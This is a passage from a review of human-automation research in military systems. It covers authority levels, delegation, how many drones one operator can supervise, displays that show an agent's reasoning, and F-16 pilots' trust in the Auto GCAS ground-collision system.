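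Weapon Safe, the control that the Army added afterwards, moved Patriot from management by exception, in which the system fires unless the crew vetoes the engagement, to management by consent, in which it fires only if the crew approves. This guards against a launch while the crew is distracted or undecided. It protects much less against a mistaken engagement when the crew looks at the symbol and believes it, since people who would not have vetoed the engagement are likely to approve it. This is a good reason to put expert teaching and longer postings ahead of changes to the controls, as Hawley's team did.

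### Delegation by contract and by play

Under both management by consent and management by exception, the machine initiates each decision. Under delegation, the operator starts the process by giving the machine a task and some limits, much as a commander does with a subordinate.

Britain's version came from the Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year defence ministry project on helping the pilots of single-seat jets. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper for a NATO symposium in 2002, describe its system of authority levels, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). Ten levels were too many for a cockpit, so PACT has six, four of them with names taken from the way army units support one another:

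- **Commanded (0):** the pilot does the task and the computer stays out of it.
- **At Call (1):** the computer advises only if the pilot asks.
- **Advisory (2):** the computer offers advice unasked.
- **In Support (3):** it advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it.
- **Direct Support (4):** it acts unless the pilot revokes the action.
- **Automatic (5):** it has full control of the task, though the pilot can interrupt.

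The In Support level is management by consent, and the Direct Support level is management by exception. PACT added the contract. Before take-off, when there is time to think, the pilot assigns a level to each task and agrees the conditions under which it may change. In one example, the aircraft releases chaff, strips that confuse enemy radar, at level 5. If less than 30 percent of the chaff remains, the contract allows the computer to drop to level 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1.

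Some changes of level depended on the pilot's condition, which the system estimated from brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and use of the controls. The designers hoped this would let the computer help a disoriented or unconscious pilot without taking authority the pilot had not given it, since an earlier "safety net" proposal to override pilots had, in their words, "proved hard to sell". Taylor and colleagues report a successful demonstration to the ministry in March 2001 and a step-by-step walkthrough of an imagined mission. They report no comparison of pilots flying with and without PACT, so the work is better evidence of how to specify a division of authority than of its effects.

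American researchers put more effort into "plays", a term from American football. The operator calls a play, for example to keep watch on a building, and the machine works out the steps. The Air Force laboratory's prototype, FLEX-IT, let a drone operator switch between flying by hand, sketching the next stretch of the route, and calling a play aloud. Nineteen drone operators saw storyboards and a working simulation, and gave favourable ratings and comments. Ruff and Calhoun report a small timing experiment on the sketching mode, in which the joystick bends a line ahead of the drone's symbol. People usually drew a route in under a minute, and the researchers estimated that this would save 90 percent of the attention needed to fly it. The estimate compares measured drawing times with hypothetical flying times, and leaves out any time the operator would spend checking that the drone was following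 the line.

The services used the same idea in IMPACT, a control station on which one operator defends a simulated military base with about a dozen air, ground and sea vehicles. IMPACT combines delegation with consent. The operator chooses a play and a place, the software proposes vehicles and routes, and the operator approves or edits the plan. Researchers later used IMPACT to test displays that explain the software's plans.

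The Army Research Laboratory tried a different structure with RoboLeader, a software agent that supervises a group of robots and reports to one human operator. RoboLeader took over much of the route planning, but the operator still had to look at the pictures from the robots. In an early experiment by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes, operators with RoboLeader finished their missions about 13 percent sooner than those who directed the robots themselves, but found no more targets. Operators found fewer targets and had poorer situation awareness with eight robots than with four, whether or not they had RoboLeader's help.

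Later studies put the operator in a convoy, supervising an uncrewed ground vehicle, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats in every direction. RoboLeader suggested route changes, and the experimenters varied how much of its reasoning it displayed. Barnes and colleagues report that across the RoboLeader studies, performance repeatedly varied with people's gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in their control of their attention. They concluded that training and decision aids should suit the individual, which is difficult for an army that has to issue everyone the same control station.

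The evidence for delegation is weaker than the evidence for management by consent, because the FLEX-IT evaluations relied mostly on operators' opinions and the RoboLeader experiments compared having help with having none. A direct test would have the same operators control the same vehicles by calling plays, by consent and by exception.

### Changing the division during a mission

A fixed level of automation may suit the quiet part of a mission but fail in the busy part. Designers can address this with adaptive automation, which changes the level by itself in response to events or signs that the operator is struggling, or with adaptable automation, which lets the operator change the level.

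The Air Force laboratory tested an adaptive system that tracked performance on five types of task and gave more help with one of them, image analysis, when performance fell. People did better with it than with a fixed level of automation, on image analysis and on other tasks, and they preferred it. But once automation was high, the system rarely returned work to the operator, because performance looked good while the software was doing the work. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall than to rise, which kept people more involved and still produced better results than the fixed level.

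They then tested whether adapting to performance contributed to the improvement. In an experiment with 24 people, one group used the adaptive system and the other had changes of level on a timed schedule. The groups did not perform significantly differently. The changes may have helped just by keeping people alert, although a study this small could easily miss a modest advantage for the adaptive system. The adaptive group also had significantly more changes, which made the comparison imperfect. Ruff and Calhoun recommend pairing participants so that one person in each pair receives exactly the changes that the other's performance triggered.

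When operators set the level of automation themselves, they took slightly longer over images than with the adaptive system, probably because choosing a level is itself work, but they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display. Strongly extraverted people chose to let the software act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people preferred that it act only with their consent.

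Whenever the level of automation changes, the operator may also forget which setting is in force. In one laboratory experiment, people assigned tasks to drones and then re-routed them. They worked faster when both jobs had a similar level of automation than when one was high and the other low, and a repeat with a heavier workload gave a similar result. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the machine is set to do. A system that adjusts every task to suit the operator could therefore confuse the operator more than a simpler one.

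*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study using STAR-SKY, a flight simulator developed by the defence company Thales and the research centre of the French air force academy. The paper has a co-author from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter through strikes, refuelling and missile threats. They flew without assistance, with an autopilot they switched on themselves, and with software that offered to take control of height and heading, which they could accept or refuse. The average performance score was 64 percent unassisted, 81 percent with the autopilot and 89 percent with the software's offers. Missed strikes fell from 33 percent to 12.5 and then 8.3 percent, and rated workload also fell.

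These figures are encouraging but weak. Paul and colleagues give only averages and don't report the number of participants or any significance tests. Nearly all the averages are consistent with multiples of one-eighth, which would fit four people flying each mode twice. Participants flew the modes in a fixed order, starting unassisted and ending with the software's offers, then repeated the sequence. The mission stayed much the same throughout, so practice would produce a similar pattern even if the software were useless. The study also did not test the most contentious arrangement the design allows, in which the software takes control without asking when time is short.

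### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Engineers have tried to answer this question with a formula. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it before it can go back to working alone. The simplest estimate of capacity is:

capacity = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, the operator can serve four others while it flies, so one operator can handle five drones (120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5).

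The formula assumes that each drone gets attention the moment it needs it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) argues that this leaves out the time a drone waits while the operator is busy with another drone, is working out what is going on, or has not noticed that it needs help. This waiting time is added to interaction time in the denominator. If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds, capacity falls to 120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3. In the paper's simulation, waiting cut the predicted capacity by as much as 67 percent, and lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Management by exception should remove much of the queueing, but the prediction still fell by 36 percent because operators have to notice a problem before they can intervene.

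Even the corrected formula works only if demands arrive at predictable intervals, which Barnes and colleagues point out is rare in combat. An operator can manage five drones that each need 30 seconds of attention at different times, but if an air-defence radar switches on and all five need new routes at once, the last will wait two minutes.

Measured results for how many vehicles one operator can supervise vary widely, as this reasoning suggests. Earlier studies reviewed by Rebensky and colleagues found that operators tracked targets better with two vehicles but had difficulty managing three or more. In another study, supervising four vehicles pushed workload past an acceptable limit for most of the mission, especially when the operator had to communicate. Simulator-based estimates rise to about 12 vehicles when the machines handle navigation and routine flying. A NATO task group on the subject,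 HFM-170, concentrated on methods and interface technology, the factors that change these numbers.

The highest figure comes from field exercises at US military training sites. Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes how one commander directed a swarm in these exercises by calling plays and making small adjustments. The last exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, though only for a few minutes at a time, and the missions succeeded. The commander supervised a much smaller number of plays, and the vehicles in each play operated autonomously, whereas people in the simulators supervised four vehicles individually.

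A claim that one person can control a given number of drones is therefore of little use unless it specifies the task, the level of authority, and the errors the person has to catch. Three or four is a reasonable limit when each vehicle regularly needs the operator's individual judgement, and the evidence for a dozen or more applies only when vehicles rarely need it. Error checking suffers most as the number of drones grows. The four drones in the convoy experiment produced four errors in five minutes, and people missed some of them. At the same rate per drone, a hundred drones would produce 20 errors a minute.

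## Showing the operator what the machine intends

Someone checking a drone's label for a soldier can look at the photograph. When software proposes a convoy route or a plan for a dozen vehicles, the operator who has to approve or veto it often has no such simple check and must judge it partly by how the software arrived at it. Researchers use "transparency" to mean how much an interface shows of the machine's aims, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty.

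### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the Army Research Laboratory's model of the same name. The model builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness as perceiving, understanding and projecting, and describes what a display would have to show about a machine to support each of these. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goal and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including constraints such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

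In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one below. The levels of the transparency model depend less strictly on one another, and an operator with very little time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome.

One of the laboratory's test cases was the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad and plans its own route to a rally point. In the example below, the robot leaves the track it was following and heads into a wood. The details are invented but follow the model.

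| Level | What the display shows | What a sergeant can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: rally point. New route: through the wood. Battery: 60 percent | Notice the change and see where the robot is going |
| 2 | Shelling reported on the track. Protecting the load ranks above arriving on time | Compare the reason with what the squad knows |
| 3 | Arrival 12 minutes later, with 35 percent battery. Ground in the wood unknown | Decide whether the delay and the risk are acceptable |

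A sergeant who knows that the shelling has stopped can see from level 2 that the robot is using an old report. With level 1 alone, the sergeant may find the detour odd but has no particular reason to object to it. With levels 1 and 3 but not 2, the sergeant might order the robot back to the track to save 12 minutes without learning that it had a report of shellfire there.

Chen and colleagues expected transparency to improve decisions, with operators accepting more of the machine's right advice and rejecting more of its wrong advice. They did not expect it to raise trust, since trust should fall if a display reveals that a machine is unreliable. They also recognized that an operator might correctly overrule the machine but then choose another wrong option, a mistake that showing the machine's reasoning may not prevent. Workload would probably rise because there would be more to read, though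 a display that did some of the operator's calculations could offset this.

Four years later the laboratory revised the model so that information would flow both ways. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) argued that a machine also needs information about the person's goals, reasons and expectations, and that each side should show what it is contributing to a shared task. In the example, the sergeant would mark the shelling as over and rank speed above protection, and the robot would replan and display a new arrival time. The revised model also traces how a change at one level affects the others. A new goal changes which constraints matter, which in turn changes the predicted outcome. If a prediction fails, for instance because the robot is stuck in mud, it has to revisit its reasoning or its goal.

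The case for the revision is reasonable, but in the experiments behind it, explanations went only from machine to person. A two-way display for the squad robot was still future work in 2018. For a program that plans missions for several vehicles, the researchers suggested a chat box, which would need either extensive user training or software that could process ordinary language. Language models have since made such software much easier to build, but a soldier under fire may not have time to type.

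### Watching a robotic mule

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) tested the original model on 45 college students, who watched the robot cross a map in six scenarios. One group of 15 saw only the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications, coloured green, yellow or red. A second group also saw zones of shelling, radio jamming and rough ground that affected the robot, and zones where conditions would help it. A third group saw all this plus the robot's predicted condition at the end of the route, with faded symbols for anything uncertain. The students answered questions, such as which of the robot's resources had dropped most recently, but never had to accept or reject a plan.

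On the four questions that the researchers compared across all groups, the average scores were 78.2, 78.4 and 76.0 percent. A combined statistical test found some difference between the groups, but follow-up comparisons did not show which groups differed. When asked why a resource had dropped, students who saw only the robot's status were right 31 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for those who also saw the zones and 79 percent for those who saw everything. The researchers left this question out of the main comparison because the status-only group's screen did not contain the answer. The answers do show that people could read the zones, a modest success for the display. Average workload ratings were 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, with no significant difference.

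Trust, measured before and after with a modified Jian scale, rose from 57.2 to 60.7 among the students who saw status and zones. It fell from 54.6 to 52.7 among those who saw only status, and from 61.5 to 60.1 among those who saw everything. The overall pattern was only just significant, no pair of groups differed significantly, and a second questionnaire, a short version of Schaefer's, did not show this pattern. The groups' scores also differed by several points before they had watched the robot do anything. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, later summarised the result as higher trust among those shown the reasoning, which is more than these data support.

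The team then redesigned the display around a small panel that a soldier could read at a glance. Icons showed the robot's goal, the main reason for its current action (time, for example) and its expected loss of resources. In the follow-up experiment, every participant used four versions of the display while also watching the surroundings for threats. The four versions let the researchers separate the effect of showing predictions from that of showing uncertainty.

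This time, participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the screen showed its goal, motive and predictions than when it showed only the goal and motive. They were also better at saying what the robot would do next, and they trusted it more. Workload did not change. Marking uncertainty as well did not improve awareness further, and trust fell slightly, though not significantly. The effects were moderate, and the choice of display accounted for roughly 6 to 10 percent of the variation in the scores. It is surprising that predictions improved people's understanding of the robot's reasons, but people may find it easier to work out why a robot chose a route once they can see what it expects to lose by taking it.

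These two experiments measured participants' awareness and how much they said they trusted the robot. Nobody had to act on the robot's plans, so the experiments cannot show whether the extra trust was deserved.

### Choosing between two plans

In two experiments built on IMPACT, the base-defence control station, college students did have to make decisions. They used a simplified version in which a software agent proposed plan A as the best way to use several uncrewed vehicles and plan B as the second best. Each problem lasted two minutes. In three of every eight problems, the student received information the agent lacked, such as a weather or road report, that made plan B the right choice. A student who always chose plan A would therefore have been right 62.5 percent of the time.

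Mercado and colleagues (2016) compared a display of the basic plan with one that added reasoning and one that also added predictions and uncertainty. The laboratory has published two different accounts of the results. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, performance was highest with the fullest display, and students were then best at accepting the agent's right recommendations and rejecting its wrong ones. Cha and colleagues report that reasoning improved performance but that predictions and uncertainty had a minimal further effect. Both accounts could be accurate if the fullest display was better by a negligible margin, in which case almost all the benefit came from the reasoning.

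In all the accounts, stated trust rose with the fullest display, which Cha and colleagues call surprising. It is also a little worrying, because they report that decisions hardly improved at the step where trust rose. Neither response time nor workload increased.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a better layout. In the original, students had to compare pie charts placed one above the other, and they made little use of the map. The new display showed both plans on the same scales for qualities such as speed and coverage, and separated uncertainty from predictions. When the agent was uncertain, hollow circles marked the affected estimates and a line of yellow text explained why. Students performed best when they had this information. Their workload did not increase, but they took longer to respond, probably because they were reading. They also expressed more trust in the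 agent's ability to analyse information.

The experiments suited explanation well because the agent's errors came from lacking a fact that the student had. If the display shows that the condition of the road by the east gate is unknown, a student who has just read a report about that road can supply the missing information. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no such independent information. Showing them the features that made a friendly aircraft resemble a missile might have given them something to question, but it could equally have made the wrong answer more convincing.

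### Reasons for a change of route

The clearest evidence that explanation can both help and backfire comes from the convoy experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that supervises other robots. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two of these experiments, each with 60 people, mostly young adults. Each person guided three vehicles through a simulated town on three half-hour missions while watching camera feeds for hostile figures and answering messages from headquarters. The researchers excluded five people who fell asleep.

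RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes, six of them wrong. The map and the messages from headquarters always contained enough information to identify the wrong ones. One group of 20 received only the recommendation. A second group also received a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third received the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours old the underlying report was.

In one experiment, the map marked hazards only on the original route. In the other, it marked them on both routes, and RoboLeader gave longer explanations that listed each hazard with a weight of high, medium or low. The percentages below are calculated from the average numbers of wrong decisions that Wright and colleagues report.

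| Hazards on the map | RoboLeader's message | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Decision time (seconds) | Trust (12 to 84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original route | Recommendation only | 93% | 46% | 7.6 | 58.6 |
| Original route | With reason | 91% | 81% | 7.5 | 54.4 |
| Original route | With reason and age of report | 94% | 56% | 8.1 | 61.6 |
| Both routes | Recommendation only | 69% | 83% | 10.9 | 51.0 |
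| Both routes | With reasons | 68% | 85% | 12.5 | 51.8 |
| Both routes | With reasons and age of reports | 74% | 75% | 12.5 | 52.0 |

When the map covered only the original route, people caught far more of RoboLeader's mistakes if it gave a short reason for its advice. They rejected 81 percent of the wrong advice with a reason and 46 percent without one, and took no longer to decide. Adding the age of the report undid most of this gain. Both changes were statistically significant. Total correct decisions changed less, because most of RoboLeader's advice was right. Out of 18 decisions, people got 14.1 right with no reason, 15.7 with a reason, and 14.7 with the reason and the age. The increase narrowly missed statistical significance, and the decrease was not close to it.

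Trust in RoboLeader was lowest in the group that caught the most mistakes and significantly higher in the group that also saw the age of the report. The 2014 model would lead us to expect this of an agent that is wrong a third of the time. A designer who chose between these displays by asking people how much they trusted RoboLeader would therefore have picked one that led to worse decisions.

With hazards marked on both routes, the explanations made no significant difference to acceptance, rejection or trust. People who received only a recommendation already rejected 83 percent of the wrong advice, but they also rejected 31 percent of the right advice, compared with 7 percent in the other experiment. Knowing more about the routes seems to have made them more willing to overrule RoboLeader but only somewhat better at judging when to do so. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments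 used different people and the problem with two sets of hazards was harder.

A simple measure of discernment is the share of right advice accepted minus the share of wrong advice accepted. With no explanation, the gap was 39 percentage points when the map covered one route and 52 when it covered both. Adding a short reason to the one-route map widened the gap to 72 points. The longer explanations on the two-route map left it at about 50.

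### Why more explanation did not always help

The laboratory's 2018 review concluded that the model helps people calibrate their trust, and that transparency improved decisions in the IMPACT experiments. It also reported the RoboLeader results, which it attributed mainly to ambiguous information and differences between people. Before the experiments, Wright and colleagues had predicted that the fullest explanations would overload people with information and so make them more complacent, meaning readier to accept advice without checking it.

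Overload is a poor explanation for the results. In the one-route experiment, the age of the report added only a few characters to the message, and overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. In the two-route experiment, where the explanations were long, average workload was 67 out of 100 without explanations, 63 with reasons, and 61 with reasons and ages. People's pupils were also narrower when they had explanations, which researchers usually take as a sign of lower mental effort. However, people who saw the ages of the reports spotted about 40 hostile figures, compared with 48 for those who saw only the reasons, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

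Wright and colleagues also suggest that low strain could mean people had stopped checking. That is possible, but if high and low workload ratings both count as signs of overload, the ratings cannot be used to test whether people were overloaded. Explanation can increase effort in other tasks. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues cite an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed them down and increased their workload.

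Ambiguity is a better explanation. An operator cannot tell from a four-hour-old report whether the fog has lifted, and RoboLeader's messages did not indicate how much the age should count. Other displays have done this interpretation for the operator. In an experiment by Rovira and colleagues, described in the 2014 report, a planning aid converted the age and quality of information into green, yellow or red. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had the colours than among those who did not. The yellow text in the second IMPACT experiment similarly gave the cause of the uncertainty.

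More precise information can also worsen performance. In a study that Cha and colleagues review, Finger and Bisantz (2002) asked people to identify icons as hostile or friendly. People did better when a degraded image alone conveyed the uncertainty than when the display added a numerical probability. None of this directly tests what went wrong with RoboLeader. A direct test would compare a group shown "four hours old" with a group shown "four hours old, probably out of date".

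The evidence on differences between people is harder to use. In the two-route experiment, people with low scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation rejected more wrong advice than high scorers, but only when RoboLeader explained its advice. Wright and colleagues concluded that the benefit of explanation depends on the person, and the 2018 review suggested tailoring explanations to the individual. But the gap between high and low scorers did not change significantly with the amount of explanation. Among those given reasons without ages, the comparison was between five low scorers and 15 high scorers.

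The high scorers also trusted RoboLeader less and rejected more of its correct advice, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were complacent. The researchers also examined spatial ability, memory and control of attention, and with so many comparisons a few would reach statistical significance by chance. An army would need better evidence before giving soldiers personalised displays.

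Another possibility would account for both experiments. The map already showed the fog on the original route, so operators learned little new about the route from a message that mentioned fog. They did learn which fact RoboLeader had acted on, and could then look for a message from headquarters reporting that the fog had cleared. A list of weighted hazards on two routes doesn't show operators which fact to check, so they have to consider all of them at once. If this is right, a display should put the deciding reason first and leave the rest for operators who ask. The researchers did not test such a display, but they could do so cheaply with the same simulator.

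### The Air Force's broader account

At the Air Force Research Laboratory, Joseph Lyons developed a separate account of transparency. Much of it overlaps with the Army's three levels, but Lyons also included the machine's purpose and its model of the human.

Purpose here means what the designers built the machine to do. The Army model includes purpose, but mostly as the machine's current goal. The difference matters when people use a machine outside the conditions it was designed for. With Patriot, for example, a display could have covered all three levels accurately without warning the crew that the system's rules suited a missile barrage better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Crews could learn this in training, but a reminder on the display might help when the situation changes.

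A model of the human is the machine's estimate of what its human partner is doing, needs or can manage. If the robotic mule wrongly registers that the squad has halted, the soldiers may not understand its plan until they see that mistake. Lyons's account also has a team dimension, which Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues summarise as showing which tasks belong to the person, which to the machine and which need both. They drew on it for their revision, and the redesigned squad-robot display already showed what the robot had registered its human teammates doing. But every version of the display in that experiment included this information, so the experiment could not show whether it helped.

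### From the model to a combat vehicle

The Army laboratory next tried to build the model into the controls of a planned family of armoured vehicles, the Next Generation Combat Vehicle. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Lakhmani and Wright, 2020) describes the project. The basic unit was one crewed vehicle with two robotic ones. The laboratory built mock-ups of two crewed vehicles, each with seven crew stations, and connected them to a simulated landscape of farmland, suburbs and city streets. The stations ran the same control software that Army engineers were testing on real vehicles, so a display that worked in the laboratory would need less rewriting before use in one.

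The project had a numerical goal. By the end of the 2019 financial year, it was supposed to improve crews' comprehension of the robotic vehicles' actions, intentions, goals and general reasoning by at least 25 percent. The team planned four rounds of design, each ending in a test against the existing interface:

- a route planner for driving off-road, with a display for comparing the trade-offs between routes
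- cues by touch and sound to help crews relate positions on a map to directions around a vehicle
- a system that turned laser measurements of the surroundings into signals the crew could feel
- guides that showed whether the vehicles were keeping formation.

The route planner comes closest to the original model because it can show a proposed action, the factors behind it and the likely result. The touch and sound cues mainly give the crew information about the world outside the vehicle. They may well be useful, especially when the radio is busy and everyone is already looking at a screen, but any benefit would be weak evidence that showing people a machine's reasoning helps.

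The 25 percent target is also ambiguous. If crews correctly answer 60 percent of questions about the robotic vehicles with the existing interface, a relative improvement of 25 percent would raise their score to 75 percent, while a gain of 25 percentage points would raise it to 85 percent. Either score would measure how well crews understand the vehicles, but a crew that can describe a robot's route and the reasons for it may still approve a bad route.

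## Pilots' trust in an automatic system that can take control of the aircraft

The US Air Force has equipped F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it away and then gives the controls back. The pilot may have two seconds to react, too little time to read a display explaining the system's plan, and may be unconscious. Pilots can override the system or switch it off, so its value depends on their willingness to leave it on. Researchers from NASA, the Air Force laboratory and California State University, Northridge, began studying that willingness in 2012, first among the people who developed and tested the system and then in the squadrons that received it.

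### How the system works

Auto GCAS deals with what the Air Force calls controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Pilots do this when they lose their sense of which way is up, when other tasks absorb them, or when a hard turn drains blood from the brain and they pass out. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, break the system's work into five steps:

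1. It places the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, using a navigation system that works out position from the aircraft's own movements.
2. It projects the aircraft's path across the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, based on where the aircraft is and how it is manoeuvring.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level, pulls up at about 5 g, and returns control once the danger has passed.

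The aircraft has to roll upright first because pulling hard while upside down would curve it towards the ground. During the pull-up, the pilot feels about five times heavier than normal.

The pilot's only visual cue is a pair of arrowheads, called chevrons, on the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot. They move in from the sides as a collision approaches and meet when the system acts. The system does not need the pilot's approval, which puts it at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder of authority, where the machine acts and then informs the person. Because the chevrons give warning and the pilot can override the system, an alert pilot has something like a veto, but very little time to use it.

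### Why avoiding collisions ranked third

The developers required the system first to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, second to avoid interfering with the mission, and third to avoid a collision. They put collision avoidance last because pilots had switched off earlier ground-warning systems that gave nuisance warnings.

A made-up comparison shows the trade-off. Suppose one design prevents 98 percent of ground collisions and pilots leave it on for every flight. A more cautious design prevents all of them, but pulls up needlessly so often that pilots switch it off on one flight in five. If collisions are equally likely on every flight, the cautious design prevents only 80 percent. (The 98 percent comes from the real system, whose designers wanted it to prevent up to that share of past accidents.)

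The Air Force and Sweden ran flight tests in 1997 to find out what pilots would regard as a nuisance. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Previous researchers had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, which is a poor guide. A jet flying level at 100 metres over a plain may be safe, while one diving vertically from 1,000 metres at 250 metres a second will hit the ground in four seconds.

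The tests produced a single limit. Pilots regarded a recovery as a nuisance if it began more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still just clear the ground. Niedober and colleagues argue from this figure that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings, because even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A useful warning therefore has to come at least half a second earlier than pilots will tolerate. Automating the recovery removes the delay while the pilot reacts, and it also helps an unconscious pilot, who cannot respond to a warning.

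The 1.5 seconds then became the developers' margin for error, which had to cover any inaccuracy in the map, the aircraft's measured position or the predicted recovery. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 375 metres in that time.

### Thirty years of development

Engineers began work on Auto GCAS in 1984, and the first F-16 squadrons received it in September 2014. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of US Air Force slides published by the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, uses this delay to argue that human distrust of automation is often "the killer".

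Distrust was probably only part of the cause. The early version used a radar altimeter, covered a limited range of flight conditions, and existed mainly to support other tests. Developers added the digital map in the early 1990s, but by 1996 the Air Force had no money left for the project, and the team looked for foreign partners. The system's prospects improved in 2003, when the US defense secretary ordered the services to halve their accidents. A Pentagon safety council then found that ground-warning systems had not reduced the rate of these crashes, and that fighters could meet the target only with automatic recovery.

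Attitudes in the Air Force affected funding for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Some officers believed that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak", and the service generally gave combat equipment priority over safety equipment. Supporters therefore promoted Auto GCAS as both combat and safety equipment.

### What test pilots and engineers said

The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the first trust study, which Nhut Ho, an engineering professor at Northridge, led from 2012 to 2014. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes the work with 15 test pilots, all of whom had flown with the system. The researchers used an online questionnaire and interviews, watched test missions, and went to pilots' conferences and social gatherings, then looked for recurring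 themes.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) appears to cover the same 15 pilots, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, could tell from the chevrons when it was about to act, and recognised its wings-level pull-up from their own training. Lyons reported in 2015 that the project's list of reasons for trust also included emotional ties to fallen airmen. Nearly every pilot interviewed mentioned a colleague who had died by flying into the ground.

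Of the pilots who answered, 64 percent said they would accept level 7 automation for this purpose, despite pilots' reputation for hating to give up control. Those with the least experience of the system chose the lowest levels. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers on the project the same question, and 80 percent chose level 7 for themselves. The engineers most often predicted that pilots would also choose level 7, which suggests that the two groups understood each other well. Pilots said they had trusted the system more, even before flying with it, because they respected the team that built it. They were also more likely to believe a recommendation from a fellow pilot than one from a manager or an engineer.

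The researchers asked the pilots and engineers to place themselves on Lee and See's graph of trust against capability, once for their first impression and once for their current view. The eleven pilots who did so generally began well below the diagonal, in the region of distrust, and ended just below it. The engineers also ended slightly below it. Both groups described their remaining caution as "healthy skepticism", which their training encourages.

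The graph is weaker evidence of calibrated trust than it looks. Pilots judged both their trust and the system's capability, so a pilot with a mistaken view of what Auto GCAS could do might still have marked a point on the line. They also recalled their first impressions, in some cases after years of experience, and people often remember past opinions inaccurately.

Several findings suggested possible problems after Auto GCAS entered service. Some pilots thought it would help their colleagues but did not mention needing it themselves. Pilots also repeated rumours that it had failed, based on crashes of aircraft that did not have it. Others believed they had flown with it when they had used a different system with a similar name.

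Overtrust was also a concern. Three of the 15 pilots said that Auto GCAS would change the way people flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. The chevrons could encourage pilots to fly lower because they show how close the aircraft is to an automatic recovery. In general, pilots who tested the system during development wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggested a simulator experiment to find out whether pilots who saw the chevrons flew lower than those who didn't, which would be a better test than asking pilots what they expected to do.

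Koltai and colleagues acknowledge most of the case study's limits. People who helped develop a system may be inclined to praise it, and interviews cannot establish what caused their trust. Pilots experienced the nuisance limit, the reliability, the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre together, so nobody could test how they would have reacted to one without the others. The team also reported speculation that pilots from more conformist cultures would rely on the system more, but every pilot in the sample was born in the United States.

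### Operational pilots

Test pilots choose to fly unproven equipment, but squadron pilots had Auto GCAS added to aircraft they already flew. Lyons later acknowledged in Air University's *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust* that pilots did not much like the idea at first.

The Air Force laboratory began a four-year field study soon after the first installations. According to *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015), researchers planned to visit F-16 bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and released a large survey in April 2015. In an early paper, *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) surveyed 142 operational F-16 pilots online and found that trust in the system was related to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation in which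 they used it. These categories match earlier research on automation, which is some evidence that laboratory findings apply to fighter pilots.

Only about 12 percent of these pilots, or roughly 17 people, had experienced an activation. Most of the others had never seen Auto GCAS act in their own aircraft, so they must have relied heavily on training, test results and what other pilots told them. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, participants could judge the drone software's advice many times in an hour.

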